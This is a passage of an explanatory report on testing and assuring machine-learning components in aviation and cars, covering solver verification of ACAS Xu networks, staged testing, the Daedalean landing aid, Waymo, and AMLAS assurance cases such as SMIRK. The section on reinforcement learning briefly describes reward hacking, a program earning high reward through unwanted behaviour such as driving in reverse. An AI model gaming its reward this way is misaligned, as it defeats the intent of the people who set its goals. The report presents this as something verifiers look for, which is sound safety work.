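The first method splits the problem into cases. Each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and within each case the score is a simple linear formula that solvers handle easily. B is always active here, because every shape is taller than 2 metres. If A is active too, the score is 10 − 4 × height − width, which is at most −0.8. If A outputs zero, the score is at most −3.5, so the score cannot exceed 0.5 in either case.

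The other method is to calculate bounds. A can't exceed 5 and B can't be less than 0.7, so the score can't exceed 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the A of a 5-metre shape with the B of a 2.7-metre one. If the solver divides the heights at 3.8 metres and repeats the calculation, the upper bounds for the two ranges are 0.3 and −4, which proves the property. The retrained detector still misses the wheelchair user, whose score has not changed.

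Checking takes longer as the network grows because each additional neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this exponential growth limits general-purpose solvers. Bounds are quicker to calculate, but they become looser with each layer, so the solver has to divide the input range more often. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools save time by ruling out whole groups of cases at once.

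### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

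Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that splits a neuron into cases only when necessary, and used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
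| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
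| Four other properties, each for a particular region of inputs | 1 for each property | All proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the requirement. The violation in the fifth row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. These proofs cover only what the networks advise. Katz and colleagues did not address whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision, which they left for later work.

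### What solvers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their solvers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is a single step.

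| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in defined encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
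| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after brightness changes of up to 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool solved every problem for VGG16 but only 62 percent for vision transformers almost 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use more complicated functions than the toy detector does, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had also removed most pictures with known violations, so false reports of proofs might go unnoticed.

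Solvers can also be wrong. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none. The organisers want every solver to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many solvers' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the network in a car or aircraft runs on rounded numbers, so a property that holds only narrowly in the proof could fail on the real computer.

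### Why nobody can prove "this is a pedestrian"

A solver needs a formula for the inputs and another for the correct output. Engineers can write "an aircraft directly ahead" as ranges of distances and angles, but they have no such formula for "a picture that contains a pedestrian". If they did, they could use it to program the detector without training data.

Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to one that a person has labelled. But "close" generally means small changes in brightness, and a pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more. One competition benchmark allows the camera to move, but by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 cases.

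Training a network to meet even this limited guarantee can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained for robustness that labelled 84 percent of small photographs correctly. A solver could prove for only 66 percent of the photographs that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 had 57 percent accuracy, and solvers could prove robustness for 35 percent of the photographs.

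A more ambitious approach puts a second network in front of the first to generate the pictures. In another benchmark, a camera-based controller keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The generator produces the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then specify the property in terms of positions and angles. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 properties and finding one violation. The proofs cover every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but not a wet taxiway if the generator has never learned to produce one. Engineers must still show that the generated pictures match what a real camera would record.

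### Conventional requirements have gaps too

Defenders of learned components reply that conventional software never had complete requirements either. Ariane 5's engineers left the new trajectory out of a specification, and Starliner's interface documents omitted one of two thruster maps. Dmitriev and colleagues note that engineers measure structural coverage partly to expose shortcomings in the requirements, which would be unnecessary if the requirements were complete.

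The difference is therefore one of degree, but it still matters. Once engineers noticed the missing thruster map, they could write it down, correct the software and check the correction. When a detector misses a wheelchair user, they can add pictures of wheelchair users and retrain it, but they can't state a rule that covers all similar cases. Retraining may also change the detector's output for other pedestrians.

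Engineers can check a learned component much more thoroughly when it is a small network that replaces a known function. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a pilot aid from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The old algorithm can serve as a detailed specification, so engineers can compare the network with it on as many inputs as they like and investigate every difference. If the network is as small as those in ACAS Xu, they can also use a solver to check the inputs between the ones they tested. A pedestrian detector has no older algorithm to compare it with, so people have to label each test picture.

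## How is a learned component tested in stages?

Engineers test a learned component in roughly the same order as any other part, starting with small, cheap tests and ending with realistic ones. The main difference is that they start by checking the network's data instead of running unit tests on code, because the training pictures largely serve as the specification. Cima and colleagues therefore redraw the V-shaped development model as a W. In the first half of the W, engineers train a network and verify it on the development computer. In the second half, they produce the version for the aircraft's computer and verify it again before joining it to the rest of the system.

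The full ladder has nine stages, although a project may skip some or run several at once.

| Stage | The component moves up when | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | The data cover the operational design domain and the labels are right | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Held-out data | Errors on unseen examples stay within the limit | Poor results in rare conditions, hidden by a good average |
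| Disturbed inputs | Performance holds up under noise, blur and glare | Disturbances that nobody tried |
| Closed-loop simulation | The whole system completes simulated missions safely | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real computer gives the same answers, on time | Faults that need real light, weather or vibration |
| Closed course or restricted range | The system copes with staged dangers using its real sensors | Situations that nobody staged |
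| Silent running | Its outputs, which control nothing, match those of a human or an existing system | The effects of its own actions |
| Supervised operation | Supervisors rarely step in, and engineers can explain each case | Failures that the supervisor prevented or failed to notice |
| Limited release | The service record matches the predictions | Events too rare for a small fleet to meet |

When a component fails at a later stage, engineers often have to collect more data and retrain the network. The new network then has to repeat the stages from the start.

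### Dividing up the operating conditions

Engineers use the operational design domain to decide which conditions to test. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, the domain must specify the range of each condition and how often different values occur. Developers use it to judge whether their data are complete (every relevant condition appears) and representative (the conditions appear in the right proportions).

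Suppose that the traffic detector's developers choose five factors: light, background, type of aircraft, distance and movement. If each has four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Pairwise testing asks for much less. Every value of each factor must appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 in all. One test covers 10 of them, so the developers need at least 16 tests. Here 16 are enough:

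| Background | High sun | Low sun behind | Low sun ahead | Overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Aeroplane, 1 km, head-on | Helicopter, 2 km, crossing | Drone, 3 km, climbing | Glider, 4 km, descending |
| Fields | Helicopter, 3 km, descending | Aeroplane, 4 km, climbing | Glider, 1 km, crossing | Drone, 2 km, head-on |
| Forest | Drone, 4 km, crossing | Glider, 3 km, head-on | Aeroplane, 2 km, descending | Helicopter, 1 km, climbing |
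| Snow | Glider, 2 km, climbing | Drone, 1 km, descending | Helicopter, 4 km, head-on | Aeroplane, 3 km, crossing |

Suppose the network misses helicopters against forest when the sun is low ahead. The table includes a helicopter against forest, a helicopter in low sun ahead, and forest in low sun ahead, but never all three together, so the detector could pass all 16 tests.

Larger sets cover more of these combinations. The table below gives the coverage of the most efficient sets possible for this example.

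| Tests | Pairs covered | Combinations of three values | Combinations of four | Combinations of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Covering pairs is enough to prevent some well-known mistakes. Cima and colleagues mention the folk tale of a network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise the time of day instead. Its developers would have discovered this if they had paired every time of day with both "tank" and "no tank".

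One picture per combination is too few for a network, because it may detect a helicopter over snow in one picture and miss one in the next. To support a claimed miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the failure-free formula from Section 4 requires about 300 independent pictures without a miss for each combination. That makes 4,800 pictures for the 16 combinations and about 307,000 for all 1,024.

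### Checking the data

Daedalean has published detailed figures for a sister product, a landing aid that finds the runway in camera pictures and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes its development and testing in a joint project with the FAA. The team collected and labelled over 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports and generated another 30,000 by computer.

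To check coverage, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 cells, using ten steps for each of three measurements. About 700 contained at least one picture. Most of the empty cells were situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from well off to one side. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and included too little bad weather. They conclude that the data were not complete enough.

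The 70 percent figure depends on how finely the team divided the positions. With a single cell, one picture would have given 100 percent coverage. With 100 steps per measurement, 200,000 pictures would have filled less than a quarter of the cells.

Some requirements concern picture quality. The landing aid's network must work when average brightness is between 30 and 140 and contrast is between 25 and 95. Software can brighten a dark picture into this range, but Cima and colleagues warn that the result may contain less information than a picture taken in good light, so developers also need to record the original brightness.

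People make mistakes when they label pictures. A consistent mistake is especially harmful because the network learns it, and if the test labels contain the same mistake, the network scores well for repeating it. At Daedalean, one team labels the pictures and another inspects a random sample of each batch. The inspectors can accept or reject a batch but can't correct individual labels.

No tool can yet certify that a data set is good enough. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a research project by Airbus Protect and two partners, identified more than fifteen factors that affect a data set's completeness and representativeness, then tested existing methods on aviation data. None of the methods could isolate even a few of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. The project still found most of the methods useful for organising an assessment. A data check is therefore useful for finding gaps,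 but it provides only weak evidence that none remain.

### Testing on pictures the network has not seen

How developers choose the held-out pictures can matter as much as how many they hold back. If they choose at random, a test picture may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture, which makes it an easy test. Balduzzi and colleagues used test sets of increasing difficulty, each with about 2,000 pictures. One contained random frames, three contained complete landing approaches left out of training, and another contained runways that did not appear in the training pictures. Only that last set indicates how the system would perform at a new airport.

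The team also calculated how far the true average error could be from the measured one. They measured each error in units of the uncertainty that the network itself reported. For the confidence level they chose, a one in ten million chance of being wrong, the margin is about:

5.8 × σ ÷ √n

Here σ is the spread of the errors, cautiously assumed to be below 5, and n is the number of test pictures. For a million pictures, the margin is 0.029. The measured average error for one of the six quantities the network estimates was 0.284, so the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

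That margin is impressively tight, but the team never collected a million test pictures. They took the averages from their much smaller validation sets and assumed, as an example, that a million new pictures would give the same result. With 10,000 pictures, the margin would be 0.29, and the true average could be anywhere from about zero to 0.57. They also left out one runway because its errors were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data, although this is the kind of problem that held-out data should reveal. They are open about both choices, and the calculation is a useful demonstration of the method, but it is not a guarantee for the actual network.

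Real evidence of this strength would be feasible to collect. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million pictures would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, plus six weeks of work for 20 labellers. But successive pictures are not independent. On the training approaches, the network's errors stayed correlated for around three seconds, or about 19 pictures at six per second. By that measure, a million pictures would be equivalent to only about 50,000 independent ones, and the margin would grow to roughly 0.13.

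Some researchers try to avoid large test sets by deriving a guarantee from the network's structure and training. These guarantees are still very weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one of just over 5 percent accuracy for a photo classifier that scored 65 percent in tests.

### Disturbing the inputs

Once a network does well on ordinary data, engineers add increasing amounts of noise, blur or glare to the data and record where performance starts to fall. The component passes if it stays within its limit for every disturbance in the operational design domain.

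Changing individual pixels is the simplest way to alter a test input. *MLEAP* also distinguishes changes to objects, to whole scenes and to the way a scenario unfolds. One of its test cases is a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. The target is to get at most 10 percent of words wrong, whatever the background noise, accent or speed of speech. This is easy to measure, but it counts all words equally, so a system could meet the target and still get one digit of an altitude wrong.

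Testers can also disturb inputs to learn what a network relies on. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of each runway picture and measured how much the output changed. If blurring a nearby road has more effect than blurring the runway's edge, the network has probably learned the wrong cue. They caution that even if a network uses the right cues, this does not prove that it will work at other airports.

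### From single pictures to tracked aircraft

A detector can miss an aircraft in one picture out of ten without harm if the next picture makes up for each miss. In the traffic detector, the tracker starts a tentative track when the network detects something new and shows it to the pilot only after further detections confirm it. If the network then misses the aircraft in a few pictures, the tracker estimates the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. After too many misses, the tracker deletes the track.

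Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how well a similar tracker works in the landing aid. They assume that the network misses the runway in 10 percent of pictures and that the misses are independent. Over five minutes, or 1,800 pictures, the chance of five misses in a row is then 1.6 percent, and the chance of ten in a row is about one in six million. A tracker that waits for ten misses in a row before giving up would therefore almost never lose the runway.

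This reasoning depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors on successive images are independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A network may fail on one image and succeed on the next, or it may be operating in conditions it handles badly, so that it keeps failing. If the overall miss rate is 10 percent but half of all misses are followed by another miss, the network will miss both images in 5 percent of consecutive pairs, rather than the 1 percent expected if misses were independent.

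| Misses in a row before the tracker gives up | Chance of losing the runway in five minutes, independent misses | Same, if half of all misses are followed by another |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 0.000016% | 16% |

The second column of probabilities is illustrative and assumes a mild correlation, which fades within about half a second. Balduzzi and colleagues measured errors in the network that locates the runway's edges and found a correlation that took three seconds to fade. They say a complete analysis would have to include such correlations.

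Waiting longer also has a drawback, because the tracker shows an estimated position for longer after the network stops detecting the target. Confirmation also delays the start of tracking, by almost a second on average if the tracker needs five detections in a row and the network misses 5 percent of pictures.

The tracker removes scattered false alarms in the same way, because they rarely line up along a believable path. But a traffic cone that the network always mistakes for a helicopter produces a steady track that the tracker won't remove, so engineers have to find that kind of error in the data or the network.

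### Checking a simulator against reality

In operation, the component's answer affects the next picture it receives. If an autonomous aircraft detects traffic late, it turns late, and the other aircraft then appears closer and from a different angle. Stored pictures don't change in response to the component's answers, so engineers need the closed-loop simulation described in Section 2 to test these effects.

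A simulator can misrepresent the physics, the sensors or the behaviour of other people, and engineers check each separately. They replay a real test in the simulator from the same starting point and compare the simulated path with the real one. They also run the network on matching real and artificial pictures and compare its errors, because a picture that looks realistic to people may still be unusually easy for a network. The most convincing check is to use the simulator to predict the results of a new real test before running it. Regulators have begun to ask for such evidence, including in the UN rules covered in Section 8.

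Testers should compare the simulator with the real system on individual cases as well as totals. If each fails 4 tests in 1,000 but they fail different tests, the totals match even though the simulator predicted none of the real failures.

The landing aid provides a measured example of a gap between simulated and real errors. To reduce the number of flights needed, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated the network's errors instead of the pictures it receives. They generated an approach, added random errors with the spread they had calculated, and ran the ordinary software that smooths the network's output. Each run takes almost no computation, and the smoothed results contained no large outliers. But the simulation drew a new error for each picture, while the real errors persisted for about three seconds. Smoothing is much better at removing errors that quickly cancel out than persistent ones,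 so the simulated results were probably too good.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

When engineers move a network to the aircraft's computer, they can run the same stored images through the old and new versions and compare the outputs. They also need to check the new version's speed, as Daedalean's team found when it demonstrated a prototype of the landing aid to the FAA on 31 March 2021. A pilot flew a small Cessna on 18 approaches while the system displayed its guidance on a tablet. This was close to silent running, since observers could compare the guidance with the view outside and with satellite positioning.

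On the first approach, to a runway in the training data, the system picked up the runway at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite track for most of the way. The failures were more informative:

- During sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer was so slow that it searched for runways only every 1.4 seconds.
- At an airport missing from the training data, the system worked on two of the first four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system gave no guidance.
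- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.
- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect.
- A wrong entry in the runway database made some of the guidance slightly inaccurate.

Only some of these problems came from the network. The slow computer and the wrong entry were ordinary engineering faults, and a hardware-in-the-loop test with recorded turns could have exposed the slow computer before the flight. Engineers still need real flights, because few people would think to include the river in a list of test conditions. The team had switched off the check for unfamiliar pictures because it was unfinished, so the flights did not test the complete design.

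The evidence for the traffic detector in flight is weaker. In Future Transport News' *Daedalean's Visual Traffic Detection System in Work* (2021), the company said its system tracked more than 95 percent of intruding aircraft. That figure means little without the types of encounter and the number of false alarms. Leonardo later tested Daedalean's system on two helicopters and detected traffic up to 2.5 nautical miles away, as Warwick reported in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System*. At that range, two aircraft approaching head-on at 100 knots each would have a useful 45 seconds of warning, but the report of a maximum range doesn't show how often the system detects traffic that far away.

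### The X-62A's learned combat pilots

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 with flight software that can hand control to an experimental program. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test machine-learning programs in close-range air combat, with human safety pilots aboard who could take over at any time.

Testing began in simulation, where a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020, although the program had perfect information about its opponent's position. Learned software first flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, and engineers revised the software between flights. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose passes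 within 2,000 feet.

By DARPA's count, the team had made 21 test flights by then and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. This is strong evidence that a team can alternate quickly between simulator and aircraft while keeping the risk under control. It is much weaker evidence that the final software was reliable. Even if all 21 flights had used one version and gone perfectly, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in seven flights.

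The safety pilot remained part of the test design after the dogfights. The Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A during a test in May 2024. The Air Force began converting standard F-16s for a larger programme called VENOM, again with pilots aboard. DARPA started work on combat at longer range.

### Waymo before driverless service

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, spent much longer on supervised operation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports over 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Waymo made its first fully driverless trip on public roads in 2015, and by late 2020 it was expanding driverless service around Phoenix, Arizona.

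Waymo tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Simulation lets engineers repeat a situation with many small changes. On a closed course, they can stage dangerous encounters with real cars and sensors. On public roads, the cars face situations nobody planned, which engineers can then recreate in simulation.

Supervised driving can hide faults, because a careful operator prevents the crashes that would reveal them. Waymo therefore runs "what if" simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over, and how other road users might have responded. In the Phoenix data for 2019 and most of 2020, Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of which happened only in these simulations. The simulated results depend on guesses about other people's reactions, such as whether an approaching driver would have braked.

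Waymo holds a readiness review before a new deployment. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company approves a deployment based on set performance measures, then monitors the cars to see whether they meet them. A new place or new operating conditions require a separate decision. The aim is to avoid "unreasonable risk", a term from car safety standards that leaves room for judgement, which Waymo's own staff exercise.

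Limited release is the last test stage, but testing must continue after it because the software keeps changing. Waymo can collect evidence from its whole fleet and restrict the service if the results are worse than expected. An aircraft supplier has less direct control once customers have its product. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that Daedalean tests each update before mechanics install it on the ground.

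## How is an assurance case for a learned component built, and can it be trusted?

The tests in Section 6 produce error rates, logs and lists of failures. In the assurance case, developers argue that these results, taken together, show the system is safe enough to use. Some regulators require such a case by law (see Section 8).

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Authors start with a broad claim about the system and break it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. The traffic detector's rule about low altitude shows the parts:

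| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that is either true or false | The detector issues no warnings below 300 feet |
| Argument | Explains why the support is enough | The detector needs a correct height and software that obeys it, so check each |
| Evidence | Gives the facts | Test results at 299 and 301 feet |
| Context | Fixes what the words mean and where the claim applies | "Height" means feet above the ground |
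| Assumption | States what the authors accept without proof here | The aircraft's instruments work correctly |

If a mechanic installs the detector in an aircraft that reports height above sea level, the same test results no longer support the claim, because the context has changed.

Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, since a reader of several hundred pages of prose can lose track of which test supports which claim. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions". GSN also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The other common notation, claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), has main symbols only for the three elements in its name. GSN lets engineers connect a claim directly to narrower claims, while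 CAE users are expected to give an argument at every step, which makes it harder to leave out the reasoning.

Authors can also reuse an argument pattern, a ready-made tree with blanks for the details of a particular system. This saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that a pattern can be dangerous when it doesn't fit the system.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a set of such patterns from the University of York, with instructions for producing the evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples and then frozen. (Section 10 covers general-purpose models, which need a different approach.)

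| Stage | What it produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the component's share of the safety requirements | The component meets its share of the requirements in the stated surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a review of them | The measurable requirements correctly express the component's share |
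| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, and checks on them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design choices, and the developers' own test results | The developers chose and trained the model suitably |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers did not use | The model meets its requirements on new data |
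| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of wrong outputs | The requirements still hold once the model is in the system |

In the second stage, engineers turn a safety need into something they can measure. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that each box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

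If a later stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. But AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, and records this as an assumption. If the hazard analysis is wrong, as it was for MCAS on the 737 MAX, a team can complete all six stages and still have an unsafe system.

The rest of the system therefore needs its own case. For self-driving vehicles, the main standard for such cases is UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the case must address and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for road performance, so two companies can both follow it and accept quite different levels of risk.

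### SMIRK, from top claim to picture

Companies rarely publish their full assurance cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* to show what AMLAS requires in practice. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it finds one.

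Its operational design domain is tiny: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and no more than one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the case needs 34 separate items of documentation. One line of argument runs like this:

1. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within this domain.
2. The hazard analysis found two hazards, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for something else. For the first, the component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
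3. The team made this measurable. Within 50 metres, the component may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians.
4. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on pictures that the developers had not used.
5. Of 92,592 pictures taken within 50 metres, the component missed the pedestrian in 2,927, or 3.2 percent.
6. For every picture, the simulator had recorded which pixels belonged to the pedestrian. A miss means that the component reported no pedestrian at all.

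The third step is the weakest. Borg and colleagues adapted their limits from earlier research and took a figure of 93 percent accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked in trials that the figure worked for SMIRK, but nothing in the case connects the limits to a tolerated rate of injuries, the way the hourly rates in Section 1 do for aircraft.

The data also came from the simulator. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance. The team trained the network on three of the figures, used two for the developers' own tests, and kept three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Splitting the data by figure was a good choice because it tests whether the network recognises figures that were not in its training data.

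### What the monitor changed

On its own, the network produced too many false detections. The team added a monitor, a second network that compresses each picture of a detected object and tries to reconstruct it. The monitor reconstructs objects less accurately when they don't resemble its training pictures, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK then leaves the driver to decide whether to brake.

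| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor cut false detections by a factor of 14 but made misses at close range 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues accepted this trade-off because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can hardly counteract sudden braking by the car.

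The last row contains a mistake. The written requirement allows 1 percent of sequences to have more than one miss, but the table of results allows 3 percent. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit, yet the report on the independent verification concludes that it met every requirement.

The results for individual people are more worrying:

| Person in the verification pictures | Misses, network alone | Misses with monitor |
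|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

When SMIRK missed the child, the child was nearly always more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover. But every miss that the monitor added was within 50 metres, and 92 percent of them involved the construction worker. Each figure appears in about the same number of pictures, so SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 8 percent of close-range pictures, which is over the limit of 7 percent. The monitor was trained on pictures of a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes, so it probably treated work clothes as a sign that the object was not a person.

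Borg and colleagues discuss the child as the most difficult group and don't mention the worker, although they also require the component to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. To their credit, they published enough detail for a reader to find the problem. A company that published only its top claim and overall miss rate would have hidden it.

The complete system did well in its own tests. In 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, it braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop. It never braked for the cubes, cones and other shapes in 13 further scenarios. The team then repeated all the scenarios with small random changes, and the system had no failures. By the formula in Section 4, fifty successful braking runs would show only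 that the car fails to brake in fewer than about 6 percent of encounters, and only if the runs were a random sample of real encounters.

Borg and colleagues list other gaps. The monitor is so unreliable at close range that they switch it off within 10 metres. The network often misses people who are partly outside the picture. The simulated roads contain almost nothing that could be mistaken for a person, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. They say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

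### Components trained by trial and reward

AMLAS assumes a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions and gradually learns which ones earn the most reward, a numerical score for their results. Its data depend on what it does, so nobody can collect them all beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a modified version, AMLAS-RL. Instead of three data sets, its third stage produces a training plan, a plan for the developers' tests and a verification plan that the developers can't see.

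The verification team must also look for reward hacking, in which the program earns a high reward by behaving in a way nobody wanted. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that gains reward for approaching its destination and loses reward for entering unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle.

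| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at least 60% of the time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle at most 10% of the time | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The targeted trials revealed two failures that the random ones had missed, and the team had to return to the third stage. This is good evidence for giving verifiers their own plan. The evidence for the second requirement is poor, however, even in the random trials, because the limit applies to each journey, and an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones could include many journeys with 30 or 40.

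The vehicle's case also includes a mathematical check, but the published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60 percent of the time. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, because the reported results make sense only if the codes are swapped back. A reviewer who looked only at the structure of the argument would not have noticed the error.

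### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, should have identified the danger.

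The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The fatal hazard, H73, was among them, and the ministry's team later classed it as "tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader said they had graded the chance of such an explosion as "improbable".

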